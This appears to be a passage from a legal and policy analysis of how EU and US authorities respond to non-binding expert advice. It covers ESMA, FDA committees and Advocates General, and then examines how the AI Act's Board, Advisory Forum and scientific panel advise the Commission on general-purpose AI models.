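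In that opinion, ESMA objected only to a rule under which Cypriot firms would give clients in other member states whatever protection those states required. It made almost the same argument as it had against Poland, but its February 2020 overview still listed the rule as part of the Cypriot measure. The Cypriot regulator thus kept a rule that ESMA opposed and dropped a more important one on which ESMA never had to give an opinion. The timing suggests that the Polish opinion contributed to the decision to drop the second rule, although Cyprus may have had other reasons.

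### Draft technical standards

Much of EU financial law leaves the details to technical standards, such as the data that a crypto company must include in an application for a licence. ESMA drafts these standards, and only the Commission can adopt them. ESMA is therefore advising the Commission, but the ESMA Regulation makes it harder for the Commission to reject this advice than most of the advice it receives. For a regulatory technical standard, the main type, the procedure is as follows:

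1. ESMA consults the public and sends its draft to the Commission.
2. The Commission has three months to decide whether to adopt it.
3. If the Commission wants changes, it must return the draft to ESMA and explain them.
4. ESMA has six weeks to send back an amended draft as a formal opinion.
5. If ESMA does not send one, or does not make the changes the Commission wanted, the Commission may adopt the standard with its own amendments or reject it.

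The Commission may not change the content without first coordinating with ESMA. The legislators wrote in the preamble that it should amend drafts "only in very restricted and extraordinary circumstances", because ESMA is closer to the markets. The Commission still makes the final decision, and can impose its version once it has explained its changes and waited six weeks. BEREC, by contrast, has no right to see the Commission's objections to its advice before the Commission acts on them.

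The Commission has sent back drafts at least seven times since ESMA submitted its main package of standards on securities markets in 2015:

- **Securities markets.** The Commission returned three drafts from the package, on the transparency of bond and derivatives trading, on limits to positions in commodity derivatives, and on exemptions for firms that trade as a sideline, according to Planet Compliance's *Commission rejects ESMA proposal for fixed income transparency rules*.
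- **Securities lending.** ESMA's 2017 draft on reporting referred to identifiers for company branches that ESMA would endorse later. A&O Shearman explains that this would have delegated rule-making to ESMA, which EU law does not allow. Mondaq reported that the two institutions disagreed over the draft.
- **Securitisation.** The Commission declined to endorse ESMA's disclosure templates as drafted. It feared serious disruption to a market in short-term debt backed by pools of loans, according to Mondaq.
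- **Long-term investment funds.** The Commission proposed amendments in March 2024, as JD Supra reported.
- **Suppliers of IT services.** In July 2024 the Commission announced in its *Communication on the intention to reject and further adopt with amendments* (2024) that it would adopt a standard on registers of suppliers only with changes. It wanted firms to be able to identify suppliers by their EU company number as well as by a global code. ESMA and its sister authorities for banking and insurance objected, but the Commission went ahead.
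- **Crypto-assets.** The Commission proposed changes to two standards on applications and notifications. ESMA (2024) accepted that there were legal limits to what it could ask for, but defended the aims of its original drafts.
- **Subcontracting of IT services.** The Commission rejected a draft because part of it went beyond what the legislation allowed. The three authorities accepted this and recommended no further changes, according to European Pensions' *ESAs accept EC's rejection of draft DORA RTS on subcontracting*.

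These cases do not show how often the Commission rejects ESMA's drafts, because ESMA has submitted many more and routine adoptions get little attention. For example, standards for companies that rate firms' environmental and social record were adopted in April 2026, and the Commission's text on separating the rating companies' different activities was broadly in line with the draft, according to Linklaters (2026).

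The Commission's grounds for refusing drafts differed between cases. On securities lending, crypto-assets and subcontracting, it argued mainly that ESMA's draft exceeded the legislation, and it largely did not dispute the technical judgement. On securitisation and the supplier registers, it disagreed about costs and practical effects. An adviser can avoid refusal on legal grounds by reading its mandate narrowly, but it may then have to leave out safeguards it considers necessary.

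Parliament and the Council can also object to a regulatory technical standard after the Commission adopts it, so ESMA may have to persuade them too. In 2012 ESMA submitted six draft standards on derivatives. Parliament's economic committee moved to reject two of the adopted standards, partly because the Commission had given Parliament too little time. Parliament withdrew its objections after ESMA brokered a compromise, according to Risk Library.

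### Where ESMA decides

ESMA can give orders on short selling as well as advice. Under Article 28 of the EU's Short Selling Regulation, it can order investors to disclose short positions or not to take them, and its orders prevail over those of national regulators. The United Kingdom challenged this power in *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (C-270/12). The Advocate General agreed that the Court should annul it, because the legislators had relied on the wrong Treaty article, but the Court upheld it.

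The conditions attached to the power were central to that result. The threat must have cross-border implications, and ESMA, as the deciding authority, must weigh the harm its measure could do to markets, consult the European Systemic Risk Board, notify the national regulators and review the measure at least every three months. ESMA used the power in March 2020, when markets fell at the start of the pandemic, to lower the threshold at which investors had to report short positions from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent of a company's shares.

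In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending ESMA's direct supervision to the most important trading venues, the companies that clear and settle their trades, and all crypto-asset service providers, which national regulators now license. ESMA would then apply its own guidelines to crypto firms instead of relying on each national regulator to choose to comply. The French, Italian and Austrian regulators had called a few months earlier for ESMA to supervise the largest crypto firms. Parliament and the Council would have to agree to the transfer, and member states with large cross-border financial industries, such as Luxembourg and Ireland, have resisted central supervision.

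## What divergence rates show about influence

Authorities follow most of the advice that the EDPB and ESMA give them, so both bodies have a low divergence rate, the share of opinions that the deciding authority did not fully follow. The rate measures how often decisions match the advice, but influence depends on what the authority would have decided without it. Nobody can observe that decision directly, so a low divergence rate does not show whether an adviser changes many decisions or none.

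### A worked example

Suppose a regulator receives 100 opinions on its drafts and follows 95 of them. In 80 of those 95 cases it would have taken the same decision anyway.

- Divergence rate = (100 − 95) ÷ 100 = 5 per cent
- Share of decisions changed = (95 − 80) ÷ 100 = 15 per cent

The same divergence rate is consistent with very different levels of influence. Suppose a regulator follows 95 of 100 opinions, which is a divergence rate of 5 per cent. If it originally disagreed with 20 opinions and gave way on 15, the adviser won three quarters of the disagreements, which is a strong record. If the regulator would have taken all 95 decisions anyway, the advice changed none of them. If only 40 of the 95 matched its own plans, the advice changed 55.

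With a divergence rate of 5 per cent, opinions may therefore have changed anywhere between 0 and 95 per cent of decisions. Even that upper limit assumes that rejected opinions have no effect, which is not always true. The Dutch telecoms regulator kept its position on KPN's networks despite the Commission's criticism, but gave better reasons for it.

### Why the rate misleads

Authorities often adjust their drafts before anyone gives an opinion, as the Cypriot regulator seems to have done when it dropped its 50:1 leverage limit. Suppose the regulator in the example had adjusted 30 of its 80 matching drafts in advance because it expected criticism. The adviser would then have changed 45 decisions, but a researcher who compared the drafts with the final decisions would find only 15.

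The adviser may also adjust by asking only for what the authority is likely to accept, which can lower the divergence rate. The EDPB perhaps did this in its recent opinions on data transfers. Suppose the adviser in the example privately disagreed with 10 of the 80 matching decisions but kept quiet because it expected a refusal. If it had spoken up and the regulator had refused, the divergence rate would have been 15 per cent, with the same decisions.

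Routine cases, such as the EDPB's opinions on corporate rules and ESMA's opinions on copies of its own CFD measure, also lower the rate. If the regulator in the example receives another 100 opinions, all on drafts that nobody disputes, its divergence rate falls to 2.5 per cent. The share of decisions changed falls to 7.5 per cent, although the adviser has changed the same 15 decisions. The rate among disputed cases stays at 5 out of 20, or 25 per cent. That makes it a better basis for comparing advisers, provided that someone can identify the disputed cases.

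The divergence rate depends on how partial compliance is counted. If the regulator accepted only part of the advice in 9 of the 15 decisions it changed, the rate is 14 per cent when partial acceptance counts as divergence and 5 per cent when it does not. Counting partial acceptance as divergence also raises the rate for detailed advice. If an opinion makes ten requests and the regulator accepts each with a probability of 95 per cent, independently of the others, it accepts all ten only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). The divergence rate is then about 40 per cent, even though the regulator grants nearly every request.

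National regulators vote on the advice that BEREC, the EDPB and ESMA give them, so a regulator that follows an opinion may have helped to write it. The regulator may instead have changed its mind in a working group long before the vote, in which case the advisory body did influence it. In both cases the decision matches the opinion, and the published documents rarely show who persuaded whom.

### US drug regulation

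Advisers and decision-makers are easier to separate at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before it approves a drug or acts on a safety problem, the FDA can convene a committee of outside experts and representatives of patients, communities and industry. The committees usually meet in public and vote, but the votes do not bind the agency. Researchers can therefore compare a committee's recorded vote with the FDA's later decision.

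*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compared the FDA's actions with its advisory committees' recommendations for 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015. The two differed in 22 per cent of cases. According to *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019), the agency was more restrictive than the committee in 62 of these cases and less restrictive in 21. Disagreement was most common on safety, where the FDA departed from 13 of 27 recommendations, usually by not taking the recommended step within a year. On approvals, it departed from about one in five.

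The FDA also disagreed more often with divided committees. This could be because united committees are more persuasive, or because strong evidence convinced the committee and the agency separately, and the figures cannot show which. The figures also reduce each meeting to a single vote, and Zhang told Brennan that the method misses the doubts members express when they vote.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covered 2010 to 2021 and found a lower divergence rate, 12 per cent, with the FDA acting in line with 262 of 298 votes. Agreement on new drugs depends on when it is measured. A year after the vote, the FDA had approved 85 per cent of the new drugs that committees supported and had not approved 88 per cent of those they opposed. By November 2022 the figures were 97 and 67 per cent, because the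 agency kept approving drugs from both groups. The median time to approval was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one.

The time window also helps explain why the two studies disagree about whether the FDA or its committees are more cautious. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was usually stricter, but it later approved 29 of the 48 new products it had held back against its committees' advice. If those count as agreement, the divergence rate falls from 22 to about 14 per cent. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA more often approved drugs that committees had opposed. Some of those approvals came years later and may have rested on new evidence, so the FDA was not necessarily rejecting the advice.

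Smaller coding choices, such as how to treat tied votes, also affect the divergence rate. Daval and colleagues excluded five ties, whereas *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* counted ties as disagreement. Counting them that way would raise Daval and colleagues' rate from 12 to 13.5 per cent.

The largest problem is that the FDA mostly chooses when to consult its committees. It held 50 committee meetings in 2012 but only 18 in 2021. Daval and colleagues cite an earlier finding that committees reviewed more than half of new drugs before approval in 2010 and 6 per cent in 2021. The agency's agreement with its committees stayed fairly steady, so the divergence rate alone would not have shown that they were losing most of their work. The cause may be the cost of meetings, greater reliance on internal reviews or the pandemic. *Factors influencing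 FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, offers a more critical explanation. It suggests that the FDA uses committees for legitimacy but avoids reconvening them before it reverses course.

The FDA also words the question, and in a few cases it asked whether to delay approval until trial results arrived instead of whether to approve. Daval and colleagues therefore offer three possible explanations for the high agreement: the committees persuade the FDA, they predict what it was going to do, or the FDA organises the meetings to favour the decision it wants. Neither study recorded the agency staff's position before each meeting, which could have separated persuasion from prediction.

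### Advocates General at the Court of Justice

The Court of Justice's Advocates General resemble the EU's advisory bodies because their opinions are public, reasoned and not binding, and because they take no part in the judges' secret deliberations. Earlier researchers mostly measured how often the Court agreed with them and found rates of 86 to 91 per cent, depending on the period and the type of case.

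Arrebola, Mauricio and Jiménez Portilla (2016), in *An Econometric Analysis of the Influence of the Advocate General*, tried to measure influence instead. They collected 285 actions for annulment from 1994 to 2014, leaving out appeals and cases without an opinion. They recorded whether the Advocate General recommended annulling the EU act, at least in part, and whether the Court annulled it. They then used a probit model, a statistical method for outcomes with two possible values, to estimate how the recommendation changed the probability of annulment. The model also controlled for who had sued, which Advocate General gave the opinion, how many judges sat, the subject of the case and the type of act.

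A recommendation to annul raised the probability of annulment by about 67 percentage points on average. An effect of that size would raise a 10 per cent chance of annulment to 77 per cent, for example. The full model predicted 81 per cent of the outcomes correctly, but guessing "no annulment" every time would have been right in 65 per cent of cases, because the Court annulled in only 35 per cent.

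The model accounts for the legal merits only indirectly, for instance through the number of judges, since larger panels hear harder cases. The merits could still explain the agreement between the Advocate General and the judges. Both read the same file and apply the same case law, so if an act is plainly unlawful, both will probably say so. Arrebola and colleagues found that the estimate hardly changed as they added more factors, and took this as a sign that they had left out nothing important. But the stable estimate shows only that the factors they included do not explain the agreement.

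Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla, whom Arrebola and colleagues cite, found that the Advocate General's opinion was associated with a similar shift, of 60 percentage points, in the likelihood of a ruling for the plaintiff. But they had included the opinion as a measure of the quality of the legal argument, and said they could not tell whether the opinion itself caused the shift.

The lawyer Sanchez-Graells (2016) raised two further objections. The study grouped inadmissible actions with dismissed ones, and because the rules on admissibility are simpler, some of the agreement may come from easy cases. It also had no control group, and Sanchez-Graells suggested using annulment cases that the Court decided without an opinion. Arrebola, Mauricio and Jimenez replied in *Creating reliable econometric models of the CJEU case law* that the Court dispenses with an opinion only when a case raises no new point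 of law, so those cases are too different to serve as a control group.

They are right about the control group, but their answer on admissibility is weaker. They said their result concerns only recommendations to annul, but the model compares those recommendations with all the others, so the number of inadmissible actions in the comparison group can affect the 67 points.

In *The elusive influence of the advocate general on the Court of Justice*, Sadl and Sankari (2017) found that in EU citizenship cases the Court was more likely to adopt the reasoning and solution of Advocates General with more seniority and certain career backgrounds. This may mean that an adviser's reputation influences the Court beyond the legal merits of the opinion, but experienced advisers may also be better at predicting the Court. They also found that Advocates General have less influence on the Grand Chamber, which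 hears the most important cases.

Vallbé and Moreno Castro, in *Political Influence and Judicial Authority in the EU*, examined 5,333 questions that national courts had referred to the Court of Justice, along with the member states' written observations. When the Advocate General and at least one government agreed, the Court very rarely took a different view. When they disagreed, it tended to side with the Advocate General. This is some evidence that expertise can outweigh pressure, because governments can resist a judgment, while an Advocate General has no further role after giving the opinion. Here too, the merits could explain the pattern, since governments argue for their own interests and may more often be wrong on the law.

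### Three explanations for following advice

An authority might follow advice because the law tells it to give the advice great weight, because someone can overrule the authority, or because it trusts the advisers and does not want to be seen rejecting them. The table compares divergence rates with the first two reasons.

| Advice | Source | Authority's duty | Fallback power | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
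| FDA committee votes, 2008–2015 | Zhang and colleagues | No duty to follow | None | 83 of 376 (22%) |
| FDA committee votes, 2010–2021 | Daval and colleagues | No duty to follow | None | 36 of 298 (12%) |
| Advocates General, legal issues in cases from 1960 to 1999 | Earlier work cited by Arrebola and colleagues | No duty to follow | None | 14% |
| EDPB opinions on national drafts, 2018–2019 | EDPB | Utmost account | Binding EDPB ruling | 0 of 36 |
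| BEREC opinions that supported the Commission on remedies, 2013 | BEREC | Utmost account | None, since the Commission could only recommend | Up to 5 of 6 |
| ESMA opinions on CFD limits, 2019 | ESMA | Publish full reasons for departing | Temporary ESMA limits, not used against departures | 3 of 26 (12%) |

The legal wording explains these rates poorly. The FDA and the Court of Justice usually agree with their advisers despite having no duty to follow them. "Utmost account" appears in both telecoms and data protection, where the results were very different. However, the number of disputed cases differs between the rows, so the table cannot show that wording has no effect. *EU soft-law* (Ausfelder, Eick and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to think that it has some. The study found that non-binding EU instruments frequently contain enforcement measures, and used a survey experiment to test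 how national civil servants respond to them. The officials perceived instruments with such measures as more binding, according to the summary in Freie Universität Berlin's *Neue Publikation* (2025). The experiment measured what officials thought, and they may act differently when a decision has serious drawbacks.

A fallback power seems to matter most when an authority has firm views. The German telecoms regulator resisted Commission recommendations on its call charges, but the Czech and Maltese regulators could not resist a veto. Poland, Britain and Cyprus kept CFD rules that ESMA opposed but did not override. The EDPB's perfect record fits this pattern, although its early opinions mostly dealt with low-stakes lists. The FDA and Court examples also show that an adviser does not need a fallback power if it only has to get the authority to agree most of the time.

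Expertise and peer pressure probably account for much of the everyday compliance. In *EU soft law in the member states*, Eliantonio, Korkea-aho and Ştefan (2021) collected studies from ten member states on competition, financial regulation, the environment and social policy, and found that national authorities and courts do consider soft law. Hartlapp (2019) compared how Germany implemented nine soft law instruments and found that efficiency gains were frequently a main driver. An authority with no strong view can save itself work by using existing guidance. The guidance then has influence, since the authority might otherwise have written something different, but this is weak evidence of what happens when guidance is unwelcome.

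The balance of interests matters as well. Mathieu and Rangoni (2019), in *Balancing experimentalist and hierarchical governance in European Union electricity and telecommunications regulation*, traced how the two sectors moved between top-down rules and a looser system in which regulators compare their experiences and revise the rules together. They attributed the differences to how uncertain the participants were about what would work and how their preferences were distributed. On that account, advice from peers should carry most weight when regulators are unsure and no one can impose a solution. That fits the Polish case, since the regulator had its own market data and was not unsure about leverage.

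Public criticism may raise the reputational risk of rejecting advice without preventing agencies from doing so. The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab despite its advisers' near-unanimous vote against it, and Daval and colleagues cite the reaction as a sign that overruling advisers without good reasons can damage an agency's reputation. If other agencies draw that lesson, they may reject advice less often, or ask for it less often.

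None of these comparisons isolates one explanation, because the systems differ in subject, stakes and choice of cases as well as in their rules. Research on the EU side is also thin. Hartlapp and Hofmann, in *Soft-Law Implementation by Courts and Bureaucrats*, cite estimates that soft law makes up more than a tenth of EU law, but note that little is known about how it is implemented. The closest example of a controlled test is the Commission's conditional veto in telecoms, which covers only two kinds of remedy. The adviser, the regulators and most of the procedure are the same for the other remedies. If regulators give way because of a fallback power, they should do so more often on the two kinds that the Commission can veto. Too few such cases have arisen so far to check this.

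## What the AI Act obliges the Commission to do with advice

The AI Act gives the Commission three advisers on general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products: the AI Board, the scientific panel, and the Advisory Forum, which brings together companies, civil society groups and academics. Only the Commission can enforce the rules on these models, so no other authority can take over a case if the Commission rejects an adviser's opinion. Only one provision in those rules requires it to take "utmost account" of such an opinion, and the Act never requires it to tell an adviser why it disagreed about a model.

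The Act's current wording dates from July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the amendments did not suspend or defer the obligations that already applied to general-purpose models. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with the changes marked.

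Providers of models with systemic risk have the strictest obligations. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the Commission can designate others. Providers must test these models, reduce risks at EU level, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

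### Where the Act calls for advice

The table lists the points in Articles 51 to 56, 65 to 68 and 90 to 93 where one of the three bodies has a role. The AI Office acts for the Commission throughout.

| Article | Step | Adviser | Wording | Reply to the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51(1)(b), 52(4) | Designating a model as having systemic risk | Panel | "following a qualified alert", or on the Commission's own initiative | None |
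| 56(2), 56(4) | Overseeing the content of codes of practice | Board | AI Office and Board "shall aim to ensure" that codes cover certain matters | None |
| 56(6) | Following how codes work | Board | Commission and Board "shall regularly monitor and evaluate" | None |
| 56(6) | Assessing whether a code covers providers' obligations | Board | "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board" | None, but the Commission must publish its assessment |
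| 66(c), 66(e) | Enforcing and applying the Act | Board | May "provide advice" and "issue recommendations and written opinions" | None |
| 66(n) | Considering a qualified alert | Board | May "provide opinions" | None |
| 67(8) | Any matter under the Act | Forum | "may prepare opinions" if the Board or Commission asks | None |
| 68(2) | Setting the number of panel members | Board | "in consultation with the Board" | None |
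| 68(3) | Enforcing the rules and classifying models | Panel | "shall advise and support the AI Office" | None |
| 90(2) | Using enforcement powers after an alert | Board | "after having informed the Board" | None |
| 90(2) | Taking a measure under Articles 91 to 94 | Board | "shall inform the Board" | None |
| 91(3) | Asking a provider for information that the panel needs | Panel | "may issue a request" | None in the Act, but implementing rules require reasons for a refusal |
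| 92(1) | Evaluating a model | Board | "after consulting the Board" | None |
| 92(2) | Appointing outside evaluators | Panel | May choose experts "including from the scientific panel" | None |

Articles 53 to 55, which set out what providers must do, give none of the three bodies a role. Neither does Article 93, which contains the Commission's strongest powers. It lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses. Article 90(2) gives the Board a right to be told about such a measure, but not to comment on it first.

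The AI Office must consult the Board before evaluating a model, so the Board has a stronger right over evaluations than over more severe measures. This may make sense, because the Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation, on which it must have consulted the Board. But Article 93 does not expressly require an evaluation before a withdrawal or recall. The scope of the duty to inform is also uncertain. Article 90(2) refers to "any measure", but it is part of the article on the panel's alerts, so the Commission could argue that it need not tell the Board about measures it takes on its own initiative.

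"After consulting" is the weakest wording of a consultation duty, but here it may have more legal weight than "utmost account". If the AI Office demanded access to a model without consulting the Board, the provider could ask the EU courts to annul the demand, and *Germany v Commission* suggests that the courts might treat the consultation as an essential procedural requirement. Article 92(1) does not say how long the Board must have to respond. The AI Office could act two days after requesting an opinion, but this would be risky because, under *Roquette*, asking for an opinion is not enough to satisfy a duty to consult.

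The Advisory Forum has the weakest position of the three. The Board can send the Commission an opinion on its own initiative, while the Act provides for opinions from the Forum only when the Board or the Commission requests them. The rules on models do not require either body to make such a request.

### The Board's part in codes of practice

The duty to take "utmost account" applies to codes of practice, which set out how providers can meet their obligations. The AI Office facilitates their drafting and may invite providers and national authorities to take part. A provider may rely on a code to show that it complies until an EU technical standard replaces the code.

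Before July 2026, the AI Office and the Board both assessed whether these codes covered providers' obligations, and they published "their assessment". Read literally, that wording did not let the AI Office declare a code adequate on its own. Now the Commission makes the assessment and the Board gives an opinion on it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56* includes both versions of the paragraph.

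The member states lost a second power in the same amendment, which removed the Commission's ability to approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. The Commission could do so only through a procedure in which a committee of member states voted. The legislators explain in the preamble that codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a provider complies with the law, so formal approval is not strictly necessary.

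That reason explains why formal approval ended, but not why the Board went from joint assessor to adviser. The preamble also expects providers to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The assessment therefore matters more now that no approval follows it, and the Board has less say over it. Article 53 still refers to an "approved" code, which is probably an oversight.

As with BEREC's opinions to the Commission, it is uncertain whether the *KPN* test would oblige the Commission to follow the Board's opinion as a rule. Either way, the Commission must publish its assessment. Readers could check whether it had answered the Board if the Board's opinion were also public, but Articles 65 and 66 do not require the Board to publish it.

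The assessment itself would be difficult to challenge in court, because a code does not bind providers and the EU courts could well find that a statement about its adequacy has no binding legal effects. The Board's opinion would then matter in court only indirectly, for example if the Commission fined a provider that had relied on the code.

### The Board and the Article 98 committee

The member states also sit on a committee under Article 98, which the Commission calls the Artificial Intelligence Committee. There they vote on draft implementing acts under the examination procedure described earlier, and they can stop the Commission from adopting them.

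| | AI Board | Article 98 committee |
|---|---|---|
| Members | One representative per member state | Representatives of the member states |
| Chair | A member state representative | The Commission |
| Votes | Under rules that the Board adopts itself by a two-thirds majority | Counted as in the Council |
| Effect | Advice | A negative vote blocks the draft |
| Matters concerning models | Codes, evaluations, alerts and enforcement in general | Rules on the scientific panel, on evaluations and on proceedings for fines, and common rules in place of a code |

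The AI Office attends the Board's meetings without a vote, but it provides the Board's secretariat and prepares the agenda, as the Osborne Clarke text shows. The Board is still more independent of the Commission than the Digital Services Board, which the Commission chairs.

The governments can bind the Commission on general rules but not on individual cases. If all 27 want the AI Office to evaluate a particular model, they can adopt a unanimous opinion through the Board, but the AI Office can decline. If the Commission drafts rules on how evaluations work, the same governments can vote the draft down in the committee. The Commission can designate a model, demand its withdrawal and fine its provider without a committee vote.

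The governments cannot force a binding vote on a disputed code either. If the Commission decides that a code is inadequate, it may replace the code with common rules, which need the committee's approval. But if the Board thinks a code is too weak and the Commission disagrees, the committee has nothing to vote on. A dissatisfied government could still press its point by threatening to oppose another draft in the committee, though the Act does not provide for such a trade.

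The Commission does not need the Board or the scientific panel to change the 10²⁵ threshold, because it does so by delegated act. It must first consult experts from each member state, and Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months, or six if either extends the period. The Board may offer an opinion while the Commission is preparing the act.

### How the panel gets information from a provider

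*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* sets out the panel's rules. The committee voted for the regulation, so the governments accepted the procedures in it.

Providers hold much of the evidence about their models, and the panel cannot demand it directly. A rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, must ask the AI Office to obtain it. At least a third of the members, or 20 on a full panel of 60, must authorise the request. The rapporteur must show that the task could not be done if the request were refused and that the request covers no more than necessary.

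The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it refuses, it must tell the panel why. It must also report regularly to the Board on the requests it receives and its decisions. Even if the Office finds a request justified, the regulation provides only that it "may" prepare a decision for the Commission to issue.

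If the provider supplies the documents, only the rapporteur and the contributors appointed to the task may see them, and only for a limited time. The Commission may appoint two contributors per task, so three people would normally have access. The panel can formally warn the AI Office only if a majority of its members, 31 of 60, agree. At least 28 of those 31 would then be voting on documents they had not read. This protects companies' secrets but makes it harder for the panel as a whole to vouch for a finding.

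Panel members who act on their own initiative also have limited access to information. They may start preparing a warning at any time without permission, but only an appointed rapporteur can request information. The Commission or its staff appoint the rapporteur, and the articles of the regulation are inconsistent about which of them does so. Members who have not been appointed must work from public evidence, their own tests of the model, or hearings with outside experts and companies. Three members can ask for a hearing, but the chair decides whether to pass the request on to the secretariat.

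### A qualified alert, step by step

Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel may issue a qualified alert, its formal warning, if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert is most useful for models below the computation threshold, because they are not presumed to meet those conditions and their providers may not have notified the Commission.

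Suppose some members find that a model trained with less computation than the threshold gives detailed help with attacks on power grids:

1. They draft an alert. It must give the provider's point of contact, describe the facts and explain the panel's reasons, along with anything else the panel considers relevant.
2. At least 31 of the 60 members vote for it. The majority is of all members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The panel's rules of procedure may, however, provide for a silence procedure, in which members who do not object normally count as agreeing.
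3. The panel sends the alert on 1 March through a secure online interface, which also allows it to correct or withdraw the alert later. If the alert is complete, the AI Office has until 15 March to process it.
4. On 12 March the AI Office asks for more test results. The alert now counts as incomplete, and the two weeks start only when the panel supplies the results. If it does so on 2 April, the new deadline is 16 April.
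5. If the AI Office decides to act, it first informs the Board. It can then request information from the provider, evaluate the model (after consulting the Board) or have the Commission demand measures under Article 93. The secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise on the measures.
6. If the AI Office decides not to use any of these powers, it closes the alert.

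The regulation does not limit how often the AI Office may ask for more information, so the AI Office can keep postponing the start of the two-week deadline. If it asked for data that only the provider has, the panel would need a separate request for information, with 20 supporters and its own two-week period, before the original two weeks could start. A cooperative AI Office would avoid this by requesting the data itself, which is one of the measures that an alert can lead to.

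Missing the deadline has no stated consequence either. In the telecoms procedure described earlier, a regulator may adopt its draft if the Commission raises no serious doubts within a month. An alert has no such automatic effect if the AI Office leaves it unanswered.

The AI Office may have to close an alert even when it agrees with the panel. The rule on closing alerts mentions only measures under Articles 91 to 93, but the Commission designates a model as having systemic risk under Article 52. Read literally, the regulation would therefore require the alert to be closed if the Commission designated the model and took no other step. A count of closed alerts could understate the panel's influence unless it separates out such cases.

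### Closing an alert without giving reasons

The regulation requires the AI Office to evaluate each alert and decide whether to act, but it does not expressly require the Office to explain why it closes one. It does require reasons when the Office refuses the panel's request for information or a national authority's request for the panel's help, although both decisions matter less than closing an alert about a dangerous model.

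The 2026 amendments sharpen the contrast. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the AI Office now has exclusive competence over many AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer or another company in the same group. A national authority that suspects such a system of breaking the rules can ask the AI Office to assess it. Under the new Article 75(2a), the AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, giving reasons if it will not act. The scientific panel is not entitled to a reasoned answer when it reports the model on which such a system is built.

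The Board may not learn of an alert that the AI Office closes, and so could not give an opinion on it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 66* includes opinions on qualified alerts among the Board's tasks, but the AI Office has to inform the Board only before it takes measures, and has no express duty to do so when it closes an alert. Members of the panel could presumably tell the Board, subject to their duty of confidentiality.

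The AI Office could send its reasons to the panel alone, as it does when it refuses a request for information. The panel's members are bound to secrecy, which should limit the risk that an explanation reveals which companies the Office is investigating or how it sets its priorities. Writing explanations would take time from a small staff, but there should be few alerts because each requires 31 votes.

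The legislators seem to have expected more from alerts. The European Commission's *Recital 163*, part of the Act's preamble, describes alerts as warnings "which trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". That suggests an alert would normally lead to an inquiry. But Article 90(2) provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers, and a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot turn a power into a duty. The two provisions are consistent if the follow-up is the AI Office's duty to evaluate the alert and decide. On that reading, the recital still supports an argument that closing an alert needs some justification.

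### Would a court demand scientific reasons?

Under *Pfizer*, an EU institution that rejects a scientific committee's opinion must answer its findings with reasons of equal scientific quality. It is uncertain whether this applies when the AI Office closes an alert from the scientific panel, and there are two good reasons to doubt it. First, Pfizer challenged a binding measure that removed its product from the market, whereas closing an alert changes nobody's legal position. Second, the panel needs only a suspicion to send an alert, while the committee in *Pfizer* had assessed the risk. The AI Office could share the panel's suspicion and still close the alert because it was already investigating the model or had a more urgent case.

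The argument for applying *Pfizer* is much stronger when the AI Office closes an alert because it thinks the panel misread the evidence. The AI Office is then disagreeing about science with a body that the legislators set up to give scientific advice. An EU court that reached the question would probably expect the AI Office to have evidence comparable in quality to the panel's, even though the regulation does not require the Office to send that evidence to the panel.

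It would be hard to get the question before a court:

- **The panel.** Neither the Act nor the regulation gives it a right to sue. Its members could hardly show that a closure concerns them individually, because they act in the public interest and have no claim to a particular result.
- **The provider.** It has standing in principle but every reason to welcome the closure.
- **Companies that use the model, and people it might harm.** They would have to show that the closure concerns them directly and individually. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office about an infringement, but that right does not entitle them to a decision on an alert.
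- **A member state or Parliament.** Neither has to prove standing, but either would have to show that closing an alert has binding legal effects. The regulation calls the choice a decision, which helps. The AI Office's freedom to investigate the same model the next day counts against it.

If the AI Office neither acted on an alert nor closed it, a member state could sue the Commission for failure to act under Article 265 of the Treaty. It would first have to call on the Commission to act and then wait two months. The Commission could end the dispute by closing the alert, so the member state could expect at most a decision, possibly without reasons.

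An alert is much more likely to reach a court if the AI Office follows it. A provider can challenge a Commission fine in the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. If the case against the provider rested on an alert, the provider could attack the panel's work along the lines of *Artegodan*, arguing that the reasoning was inconsistent or that the evidence did not support the conclusion. The panel therefore has good reason to write its alerts carefully, while the AI Office has less legal reason to record why it closed one.

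### How independent the panel is

The Act forbids panel members to take instructions from anyone in their work for the AI Office. They may not be employees of an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publish their interests. These rules protect them well against industry. They offer much less protection against the Commission, which receives the panel's advice and controls most of its organisation:

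- **Membership.** The Commission selects the experts after a public call and decides how many there will be, in consultation with the Board. Terms last two years and are renewable, and the regulation sets no criteria for renewal.
- **Leadership.** The panel recommends a chair and vice-chair, and the Commission appoints them.
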